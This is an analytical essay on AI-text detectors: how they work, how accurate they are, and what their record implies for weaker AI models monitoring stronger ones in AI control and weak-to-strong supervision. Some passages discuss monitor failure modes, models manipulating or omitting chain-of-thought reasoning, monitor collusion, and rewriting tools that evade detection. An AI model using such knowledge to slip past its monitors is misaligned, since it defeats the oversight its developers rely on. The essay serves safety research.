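# What the record of AI-text detectors implies for weak models monitoring strong ones

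## The argument from text detectors to model monitors

An AI-text detector is a program that judges whether a machine or a person wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to check homework, and the detectors' mistakes there are well known. Their record is also relevant to AI safety, because it bears on whether a less capable AI model can reliably monitor a more capable one.

OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text on January 31, 2023 and withdrew it on July 20. It attributed the withdrawal to the detector's "low rate of accuracy" in a notice now at the top of the original announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). At launch, OpenAI had reported that the classifier flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones in a "challenge set" of English texts. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, said at the time that the method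 "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes" (Fortune, 2023).

The classifier was itself a language model. OpenAI had taken an existing model and trained it further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one from a person and one from a machine, with the machine texts coming from several organisations' models. So here was one AI model judging the output of others, and doing it badly. It is tempting to generalise, and the generalisation goes like this:

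1. A text detector is a model that judges another model's output.
2. The detector is often the weaker of the two, meaning smaller or less capable in general.
3. Detectors have proved unreliable.
4. So weak models that monitor strong ones will be unreliable too.

In this argument, a monitor is a model that reads another model's outputs, actions or reasoning and scores how likely misconduct is. The generator is the model whose text or actions are being judged.

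No identifiable person has made the whole argument, though several people have held parts of it. Premise 3 was close to common opinion in 2023. *It's impossible to detect LLM-created text* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, described an arms race in which the detectors "have been losing badly from the beginning". In *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted OpenAI's answer to whether detectors work ("In short, no") and did not expect them to win. Both writers were discussing text and drew no conclusions about AI oversight.

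Roman Yampolskiy (2023) reached a similar conclusion on other grounds in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict certain capabilities before they emerge, even if the monitor is itself an AI, because such systems are complex and their parts interact unpredictably. Predicting capabilities, however, seems harder than noticing a bad action in a log.

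The closest thing to the full argument is a remark by Eric Mitchell, who developed the detector described in *DetectGPT* (2023) and later joined OpenAI. At a Hoover Institution seminar, he conceded that "evasion might just be easier than detection". If so, anyone running a monitor should worry. But the remark doesn't address relative capability, since a detector as capable as its generator would face the same disadvantage.

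### Why safety research needs weak supervisors

If the conclusion were true, it would undermine two lines of research. One is weak-to-strong supervision, which means training or judging a strong model with labels or verdicts from a weaker one. Researchers study it because developers now steer models largely by having people rate their behaviour, and people will not be able to rate, say, a million lines of very complicated code from a superhuman system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying the problem early by putting a small model in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy of the large model trained on correct answers.

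The large model did better than its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two, though results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the finding counterintuitive, since training pushes the strong model to fit the weak one's labels, yet it does not merely imitate them. Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the weak labels only have to draw it out. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, two of the four people credited with OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, also co-wrote the paper by Burns and colleagues. The detector's failure did not put them off the idea that a weak model might usefully supervise a strong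 one.

The other line is AI control, which means safety measures designed to work even if the strong model tries to get around them. These measures often use a weaker, trusted model as the monitor, because a developer who suspects its best model of misconduct cannot settle the matter by asking that model or a copy of it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists as an open research problem how people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" can monitor smarter, untrusted ones. That trust is limited because nobody has verified the alignment of the overseers either, which the same document names as a core gap.

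The detector record, if it transfers at all, is a more direct problem for control than for weak-to-strong training. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model may learn from the weak model's flawed supervision and still generalise to something better. But if a monitor misses a harmful action and nothing else catches it, the action goes through.

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's main strategy has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, but Pachocki reported that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise concluded that the foundations of current oversight are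 likely to erode and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

However, the three causes that Pachocki gives are changes in the models, not weaknesses in the monitor. Models now mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. A stronger monitor reading the same text would face all three problems.

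### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Detectors and monitors usually produce a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. In AI control, the score measures suspicion and usually decides what a human audits, as *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) explains. To see how the standard measures work, suppose a detector scores ten texts from 0 to 100, where a higher score means "more likely a machine". A machine wrote five of them and people wrote the other five.

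| Score | 95 | 88 | 75 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | machine | machine | person | machine | machine | person | machine | person | person | person |

With the threshold at 60, the detector flags four texts. Three are among the five machine texts, so the detection rate (the share of guilty cases flagged) is 60%. The other two machine texts are misses, or false negatives. The fourth flagged text is one of the five written by people, so the false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases flagged) is 20%.

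Lowering the detector's threshold flags more of the machine-written texts but also more of the human ones. At a threshold of 80, the detector flags no human texts but only two of the five machine texts. Lowering the threshold to 28 flags all five, along with two texts written by people. No threshold classifies every text correctly, because one human text scored 75, higher than three of the machine texts.

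AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random guilty case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the machine text scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one machine text and one human text, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Despite this seemingly good score, a user who tolerates no false accusations still misses three out of five machine texts.

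OpenAI's 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate describe one operating point of this kind. They correspond to an AUROC of about 0.59, not far above guessing, if the detector's output is treated as a yes-or-no verdict and ties count half. The low detection rate was presumably partly a choice, since OpenAI said it set the threshold in its web version to keep false positives down.

### What the inference takes for granted

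The first three premises do not entail the conclusion. It follows only if detectors do fail, they fail because they are weak, and monitoring another model's conduct is the same kind of task as detecting AI-written homework.

Detectors did fail in 2023, but by 2026 their results were more mixed. The Decoder reported that when Epoch AI, a research group, tested three widely used detectors, they caught plain machine text almost perfectly but missed up to one text in five when the generator imitated a particular author's style. Whether a detector is reliable enough also depends on its use. OpenAI warned against making its classifier the primary basis for a decision, and offered it as a complement to other methods. Mitchell, though pessimistic about evasion, thought detectors could sift large amounts of text before human analysts looked at the doubtful cases. A score too inaccurate to prove that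 a student cheated may still be good enough to decide what a person reads first, which is roughly what a monitor's suspicion score is for.

The most doubtful assumption is that detectors failed because they were weaker than the models they were judging. OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of its classifier, so we cannot tell from it whether the detector in the most famous failure was the weaker model. In advice that Schneier quoted, OpenAI described ChatGPT's answers as random when it was asked whether it had written a given essay. When ChatGPT did write the essay, the judge and the generator are the same model, so a capability gap cannot explain why the answer is worthless. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) even reports that small models were better than large ones at recognising text from other models, so size can count against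 a detector.

A judge's knowledge may matter more than its intelligence. Some generators embed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their text. The statistician Ambuj Tewari points out in Fortune (2025) that a tool with the vendor's secret key can check for this pattern. The tool needs very little intelligence because the key gives it information that the text alone does not supply.

The same idea appeared in work on AI oversight before ChatGPT. Arbital's *Informed oversight* holds that an agent can have difficulty overseeing even a less intelligent one. In a standard illustration, which the researcher Paul Christiano raised and William Saunders takes up in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, an agent with access to a library has to write an original critical analysis. An overseer who has not read the book the agent copied from may well reward the plagiarism,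 however intelligent the overseer is.

Direct tests of monitors give mixed evidence. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy on cases that a 20-line program could separate perfectly, and the shortfall had no detectable relation to capability. Giving seven of the models an explicit procedure raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%, so their main problem had been the lack of an instruction about what to compare. However, a sample of nine models can reveal only a large effect of capability, and capability may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

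*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a larger effect of monitor capability. The monitors had to find errors in a chain of reasoning step by step, before seeing its conclusion. The false-positive rate ranged from about 3% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to about 82% for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and most of the false alarms came from the weaker monitors. At the highest rate, a monitor used as a gate would stop about four in five sound processes, which would make it useless. The two results are compatible if capability matters when the monitor has to follow difficult reasoning, but matters much less when it only has to know where to look. In that case, weak monitors are unreliable on some tasks but not others, and we can't determine which from a general argument about detectors.

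Detecting and monitoring differ in ways that weaken the argument's remaining assumption, that they are the same kind of task. A detector is used to identify where a text came from, and sometimes the text doesn't contain that information. OpenAI's own example is a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it, so no detector could identify the author. A monitor is used to judge whether something is harmful, and deleting a company's backups is harmful whoever does it. The monitor's operator often has more information as well. Mitchell noted that it is far easier to establish that a text came from a particular model by watching at the point of access, which a developer monitoring its own model can already do.

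Other differences make the monitor's job harder. One can often guess that a machine wrote an essay without understanding the essay, but judging whether a million lines of code are safe to run may require understanding them, so a monitor less capable than the model it watches should do worse at this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) requires not only that the monitor be capable, but also that it not collude with the model it watches and not be misled by rationalisations in that model's reasoning. Homework checkers have given no evidence on collusion, since a student's chatbot and a school's detector have had no occasion to cooperate.

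## How text detectors work and how accurate they are

Most text detectors are of two types. Likelihood-based detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Trained classifiers, such as the one OpenAI withdrew, learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. The leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers, but likelihood-based detectors make it clearer why machine text is detectable.

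### Measuring predictability

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well those predictions fit a particular text. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the probability of each token that actually came next, averages over the text's L tokens and reverses the sign:

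log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four words of "She drank her tea" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 (figures invented for easy arithmetic). The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Changing the last word to "ink", with a probability of 1/64, raises the log-perplexity to 1.73 and doubles the perplexity to about 5.7.

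*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers train language models to minimise perplexity, so text from one model tends to have low perplexity for another. People choose unlikely words more often. The simplest detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

Detecting machine text by its low perplexity works poorly, because perplexity also depends on the topic. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, since "capybara" and "astrophysicist" hardly ever occur together. The prompt contained both words, but a detector that receives only the answer can't take the prompt into account. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem.

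*DetectGPT* gets around the difficulty by comparing a text with altered copies of itself, which are about the same topic. A later and cheaper variant, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), sums up the original procedure as perturb, score and compare:

1. A small gap-filling model replaces random two-word stretches until it has changed about 15% of the words. It does this up to 100 times, which gives 100 slightly different copies.
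2. The language model suspected of writing the text computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. If the result is large, it flags the text.

The idea is that a model's wording tends to sit near a local peak of probability, where almost any small change makes the text less likely. Changes to a person's wording may move the probability either way, because it usually isn't at such a peak. In effect, the model gives one phrasing a higher probability than others that a person would find equally good.

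In 2023, this comparison reached an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, against 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. The method works best when the suspected model itself does the scoring, but ChatGPT's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities. Accuracy fell when a different model did the scoring.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models, by default two versions of Falcon-7B. It doesn't need the suspected model or altered copies of the text. Its score is the text's log-perplexity under one of the models divided by what they call cross-perplexity. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other at each position, whatever word actually came next. It estimates how surprising any language model's writing would be at that point.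 A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a machine would have made it, given its subject.

"She drank her tea" and "She drank her ink" have the same cross-perplexity, because they differ only in the last word and the predictions at each position depend only on the words before it. If the logarithm of that cross-perplexity is 1.3, the ratios are 1.04 / 1.3 = 0.80 for tea and 1.73 / 1.3 = 1.33 for ink. Binoculars flags scores below about 0.90, so it would classify the tea sentence as machine-written and the ink sentence as human, although four words are far too few for a real verdict. The capybara passage, which raw perplexity gets wrong, scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flags it as machine-written.

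In early 2024 Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, without having seen any ChatGPT output beforehand. But some human texts are predictable too, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. One was the United States Constitution, which language models have largely memorised and which scored 0.76. They argue that this is consistent with what the score measures, which is whether a language model would be likely to produce the text. That is true, but people who write predictably could still be wrongly flagged.

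### Learning from labelled examples

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects human and machine texts, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The developer doesn't have to assume anything about what distinguishes machine text, but the network may learn an irrelevant difference. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the machine examples are essays, it may learn to recognise essays rather than machine text.

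*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs tries to prevent this. Emi and Spero work at the company, so all the figures in the report are the vendor's. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when there was little machine text that could have been included by mistake. For each human document in the training set, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror", a document on the same topic and of about the same length. For a review, they gave the model the business, the number of stars and the word count. For an essay, they prompted the model first for a suitable title and then for an essay with that title. They also removed giveaways such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would have learned to rely on little else.

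More data of this kind stopped helping beyond about 40,000 examples per type of text. Accuracy levelled off and never passed 98%, apparently because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything further. To find harder ones, Emi and Spero ran the classifier they had so far over the large pool of human documents and picked out those it wrongly flagged as machine-written. They generated a mirror for each, added both versions to the training set and trained the classifier again, repeating the cycle for as long as it helped. Without the mirrors, the classifier could learn that anything resembling these odd human documents is human, and then miss the machine versions.

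The vendor reports that this retraining cut the false-positive rate on human texts kept out of training from 2.29% to 0.02%. The vendor deliberately excluded email from training, and its report gives two different false-positive rates for email after retraining, 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the current version of Pangram's detector. These vendor figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC above 0.996. They presumably come from different tests.

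### What independent tests found

The most thorough outside comparison is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two economists at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The economists ran all the texts through three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and a free classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on GPT-2 output.

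The table gives the error rates by text length. Long texts are novel excerpts and résumés (averaging about 800 to 1,000 words), medium ones are news and blogs (200 to 460), and short ones are reviews (80 to 130). Each range of error rates covers the two genres in that length group, and the ranges for misses also cover the four generators.

| Detector | Long: false positives | Long: misses | Medium: false positives | Medium: misses | Short: false positives | Short: misses |
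|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.6% | 0–0.3% | 0–2.1% | 1.7–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% |
| RoBERTa | 53–69% | 1–22% | 65–78% | 6–29% | 31–52% | 17–51% |

The commercial detectors were far better than OpenAI's 2023 classifier, while the free one was useless. All three commercial detectors did worse on short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% on the shortest restaurant reviews, and it missed noticeably more of the very short news items from two of the generators. GPTZero missed substantially more. OriginalityAI did not return scores for some of these passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison.

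These error rates are somewhat lower than a teacher or an editor would see, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated the texts they were testing, which a teacher or an editor cannot do. This made little difference for Pangram. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the generator. OriginalityAI was much more sensitive to the threshold. At 0.5, it missed 37% of the passages from Claude Opus 4, even though its AUROC on novel excerpts from the same generator was 0.9999. Nearly every machine-written excerpt scored higher than nearly every human one, but many of the machine-written excerpts still scored below 0.5, and the best threshold for novels was 0.0032.

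A detector can have an almost perfect AUROC and still miss a third of what it should catch. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) argues that a detector in real use needs one threshold, set in advance, that holds up across kinds of text. AUROC doesn't show whether such a threshold exists, and it gives equal weight to parts of the curve where the false-positive rate is too high to accept.

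Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors under what they call a policy cap. The user chooses the highest tolerable false-positive rate, say 0.5%, sets each detector's threshold to stay under it, and compares the resulting miss rates. Someone who worries more about missed machine text than false accusations can cap the miss rate instead. Pangram was the only detector to meet a 0.5% false-positive cap without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. At their strictest cap, 0.01%, it still missed only around 1% of the text from most generators. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did poorly under that cap but much better under a cap of 1%.

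With 1,992 human passages, however, a single false positive is a rate of 0.05%, so the strictest cap means no false positives in this sample. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. A university that checks 100,000 essays couldn't tell from a test of this size whether to expect 10 false accusations or 150.

Jabarian and Imas also passed every machine text through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages and missed slightly more of the shorter ones. OriginalityAI's miss rate rose to around 5% on longer texts and up to 21% on shorter ones. GPTZero missed about half or more of the texts in most genres. The study tested only one rewriting tool, on its default settings, and Epoch AI's later test suggests that detectors have more trouble with text that imitates a particular author.

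*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) includes a larger check on false positives. To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, the researchers needed to know how often their detectors err. They tested them on web pages archived before 2022, when hardly any machine text was online, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 such pages, a rate of 0.01%. This is compatible with the vendor's figure of 0.0041%, because two flags are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Pangram gave the researchers free credits but had no say in the work.

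The free detectors did much worse on the same kind of material. Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds of Binoculars and of Open Pangram, a smaller model that the company gives away, so that each would flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. On English web pages from before 2022, Binoculars flagged 3.0% and Open Pangram 4.5%. On pages that mixed English with another language, Open Pangram flagged 28.5%. Its mistakes clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them rather than the prose. So a threshold that flags 1% of one collection of human writing can flag at least three times that share of another.

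Even the best detector missed machine text more often than its vendor's figures suggest. The overlap figures that Visokay and colleagues report imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the machine text in RAID, a public collection of texts mostly from 2023-era generators. It missed 29% in languages other than English. Indicator (2026), a publication about digital deception, reported in June that Pangram often misclassifies machine text that rhymes.

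The best detectors are now reliable on English prose of reasonable length that nobody has tried to disguise. Many others, including some that are free to download, are still unreliable.

### Why accuracy rose while generators improved

Detection has not become less accurate with each new generation of generators, even if better generators write more like people. This is partly because the detectors changed too. The free RoBERTa classifier did not change, and its accuracy appears to have fallen. In 2023, *DetectGPT* reported that a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output, apparently the same one, had an AUROC of 0.92 on news articles by GPT-3. On news articles by the four generators in Jabarian and Imas's test, the free classifier's AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47.

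If the new generators' articles had become indistinguishable from those of human journalists, the AUROC would have been 0.5. For the two Claude models it was about 0.40, so the classifier tended to rate the human articles as more machine-like than the machine ones. The two kinds of article still differed, but in this respect the difference was the reverse of the one the classifier had learned from GPT-2. A detector trained on newer examples could learn the new difference, and the commercial ones evidently did.

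In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose that detectors can still tell AI text from human text because they pick up patterns left by instruction tuning. In this stage, developers train a base model, which has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people, to behave as a helpful assistant. Chatbots are base models that have gone through instruction tuning and related training.

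Xu and colleagues tested this on two openly available models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, each in a base version and an assistant version. They took the first sentence of 256 human passages and 256 machine passages, had each version continue from it, and gave only the continuation to GPTZero and Pangram. When the Llama base model continued a human sentence, the average probability of a human author was 96.7% from GPTZero and 98.8% from Pangram. For the assistant version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen and for continuations of machine-written sentences.

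The two versions of each model are the same size and share nearly all of their training, so neither size nor the shared training can explain the gap. If anything, the assistant version is more capable at most tasks people care about, and it was easier to detect.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the assistant versions more training on ordinary educational web pages, using only next-word prediction and making no reference to detectors. The models' continuations regained much of the human-likeness that instruction tuning had removed. The detectors therefore seem to respond to the state in which training leaves a model rather than to a quality that all machine text shares.

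The hypothesis also fits what is known about how the detectors were built. Pangram's mirrors are answers to instructions such as "write an essay with the following title", so the machine half of its training data consists of text written by assistants. Emi and Spero mention overused phrases like "delve" and "it is important to note" as giveaways. Developers of different chatbots use broadly similar methods to turn base models into assistants, which would explain why a detector can recognise text from generators it was not trained on. Hans and colleagues instead argued in 2024 that modern models resemble each other because they have similar architectures and learned from much the same web text. But that applies equally to base models, and GPTZero and Pangram classified their text as human.

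The result may mean that base-model text is inherently hard to tell from human text, or that these detectors never learned to detect it. Older research supports the second explanation, at least in part. The main comparison in *DetectGPT* used five generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX. All were base models, and the method could detect their output even though that text lacked an assistant's habits. However, the method had access to the generators' own probabilities, and those generators were much weaker than today's.

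Xu and colleagues leave this question open. They also do not settle whether turning a model into an assistant must leave traces or whether better training methods could avoid them. Their evidence comes from small models, and nobody outside the leading labs can run the same comparison on a frontier model, because the labs do not release the base versions. If the explanation holds for larger models, how easily a model's text can be detected depends heavily on how its developer finished training it. A lab could then make its model's text much harder to detect without making the model more capable. It could also make the model more capable while leaving its text just as easy to detect.

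## Detectors weaker or stronger than the model they judge

The argument from detectors to monitors assumes that detectors failed because they were weaker than the models they judged. "Weaker" can mean that a detector has fewer parameters than the generator, is less capable in general, or was trained on too few relevant examples. These often go together, since newer models tend to be more capable and trained on more recent text. But several experiments changed one while keeping the others roughly fixed.

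### Grover against Grover

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, outlet and date, in sizes of 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They made each detector by further training a Grover model on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 written by a Grover generator. They did this for every combination of detector and generator size, then repeated it with detectors built from two other language models, GPT-2 and BERT.

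The table gives the share of articles that each detector classified correctly when it saw one article at a time. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | 124M generator | 355M generator | 1.5B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover, 355M | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Grover, 124M | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2, 355M | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2, 124M | 81.8% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
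| BERT, 340M | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| BERT, 110M | 82.0% | 75.0% | 67.2% |

Each row shows one detector's accuracy as the generator grows, and each column compares different detectors against the same generator. Accuracy is 90% to 92% when the detector and generator are Grover models of equal size, and at least 98.7% when the detector is larger. Against the 1.5B generator, accuracy falls to 79.5% for the 355M detector and 71.3% for the 124M detector, which makes more than three times as many mistakes as the 1.5B detector.

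These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because Zellers and colleagues adjusted each generator's settings to make detection as hard as possible. The detectors did better when they only had to pick the machine's article from a pair, one human and one machine, with the same headline. In that test, the 355M detector was right 88.7% of the time against the 1.5B generator.

A detector's resemblance to the generator seems to have mattered as well as its size. Against the 1.5B generator, roughly tripling the detector's size raised accuracy by 8.2 points for Grover, but only 2.4 points for GPT-2 and 0.8 for BERT. The smallest Grover detector did slightly better against that generator than the GPT-2 and BERT detectors nearly three times its size. Size did help BERT a lot against the smallest generator.

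Zellers and colleagues explain this by the way a generator chooses its words. It samples each token from the probabilities it has computed, but it usually excludes the least likely tokens because they tend to lead to nonsense. Suppose it always excludes the bottom 4% of probability. Its articles then never contain a token from that tail. If people's word choices followed the same probabilities, a human article of 500 tokens would avoid the tail only about once in 700 million times (0.96 to the power of 500). A detector that knew exactly where the tail began would almost never make a mistake. But the tail depends on the generator's own predictions, so a detector that predicts text differently has trouble locating it.

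Unlike the smaller detectors, the equal-sized Grover detectors each started from an earlier saved version of the generator, which was an unusual advantage. Some of their apparent strength in the table therefore comes from familiarity with the generator.

### Changing the examples and keeping the detector

The detectors in the table were trained on thousands of articles from the generator they were judging. Zellers and colleagues also tried giving the detector only 16 to 256 articles from the 1.5B generator, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. When they added articles from the 355M generator to bring the training set to 5,000 machine-written articles, accuracy rose to about 78%. Accuracy approached 92% as the share of articles from the 1.5B generator increased.

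That last figure matches the 1.5B detector in the table, so they presumably used that detector. If so, a detector as large as the generator, and of the same kind, was useless until it had enough examples. The choice of examples moved its accuracy by about 40 points, twice the 20-point gap between the largest and smallest Grover detectors against that generator.

OpenAI ran a similar test when it released GPT-2 in stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, used one detector size throughout. They started from a version of RoBERTa with 356 million parameters, which is not designed to generate text, trained it on the output of one size of GPT-2, and tested it on the output of every size. With one common method of choosing tokens, the results at the extremes were as follows:

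| The detector trained on text from | Accuracy on the 124M model | Accuracy on the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 96.9% | 96.0% |

A detector trained only on the weak generator's output lost 20 points of accuracy on the strong generator's. A detector trained on the strong generator's output did well on both, even though the strong generator had more than four times as many parameters as the detector. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the output of larger models would become harder to detect. Their figures support this, but the effect is small when the detector is trained and tested on output from the same model. Accuracy was then 99.3% for the smallest model and 96.0% for the largest.

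RoBERTa also made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equal size, which partly contradicts the finding that Grover is the best detector of its own text. The two studies used different texts and different amounts of tuning against the detector, so it is hard to say which result holds more generally.

In another of their comparisons, a large model without labelled examples did worse than a simple classifier trained on them. They had the 1.5B GPT-2 model compute the total probability of each text and flagged texts on that basis alone. This method was right 83% to 85% of the time when the generators sampled only from their 40 most likely tokens. The classifier, which looked at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, scored 93% to 97% on such text.

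None of these generators had gone through instruction tuning, so the 2019 results provide little direct evidence about chatbots. If Xu and colleagues are right that current detectors rely on traces of that tuning, a detector of chatbot text only has to recognise an assistant's habits. A fairly small model might manage that, even if it predicts words less well than the generator does.

### When larger detectors do worse

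Detectors that rely on a model's probabilities and have no training examples can perform worse when that model is larger. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* used the altered-copies test from *DetectGPT* and had 23 models compute the probabilities. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, from the same family and more than 50 times as large, reached 0.58. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

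Longer training had a similar effect. In a family of models with saved intermediate versions, the fully trained version was consistently the worst detector, and one from the middle of training was the best.

The researchers' explanation is that a large, fully trained model fits human writing closely and so gives it a high probability. The probability peak that the test looks for appears mainly at wording the model might have produced itself. A small model fits language less closely and rates a wide range of machine text as more typical than human text, so the test works on many generators.

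They add that a model tends to respond in this way to text from generators of its own size or larger, so a small model can detect more generators. This part doesn't fit the ChatGPT result very well, because OPT-6.7B barely beat guessing on ChatGPT's text even though ChatGPT was presumably the larger model. Each test used only 300 human and 300 machine passages, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.45 is too large to be chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about weak monitors. The larger models did worse on the test because they were better at predicting text.

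### Small trained detectors and current generators

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) at Pangram Labs built a detector that estimates how much of a text is due to AI editing. They trained versions with 3, 8, 12 and 24 billion parameters on the same 60,000 texts. The machine-written and machine-edited ones came from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their developers don't disclose the sizes of these models, but all three are probably much larger than 3 billion parameters and are certainly more capable than the small open models inside the detectors.

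In one of two training variants, the 3B version correctly judged whether a text involved any AI 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the 8B version, 93.3% for the 12B version and 94.0% for the 24B version. Flagging every text would have scored about 69%, because most of the test texts involved AI. An eightfold increase in size raised accuracy by just over one percentage point. The 8B version of this variant was better than the 24B version at identifying texts written entirely by AI.

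Size had more effect on the harder task of sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Thai and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. In the variant they selected, the 24B version scored 0.904 and the 3B version 0.855. The 24B version's score fell to 0.850 on texts from Llama 3.3 70B, a generator whose output it had not trained on, so the drop was about as large as the gap between the two sizes.

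A detector's size may matter more for text unlike its training data. Pangram 4 missed 29% of a set of non-English machine-written texts, and Visokay and colleagues found that an openly available detector missed 64% of the same texts. We can't tell whether that gap comes from the detectors' sizes or their training data.

### Chatbots as detectors

When ChatGPT was new, asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote an essay was useless, but it now works well. To find out what changed, researchers have compared old and new language models as detectors without training any of them for the task.

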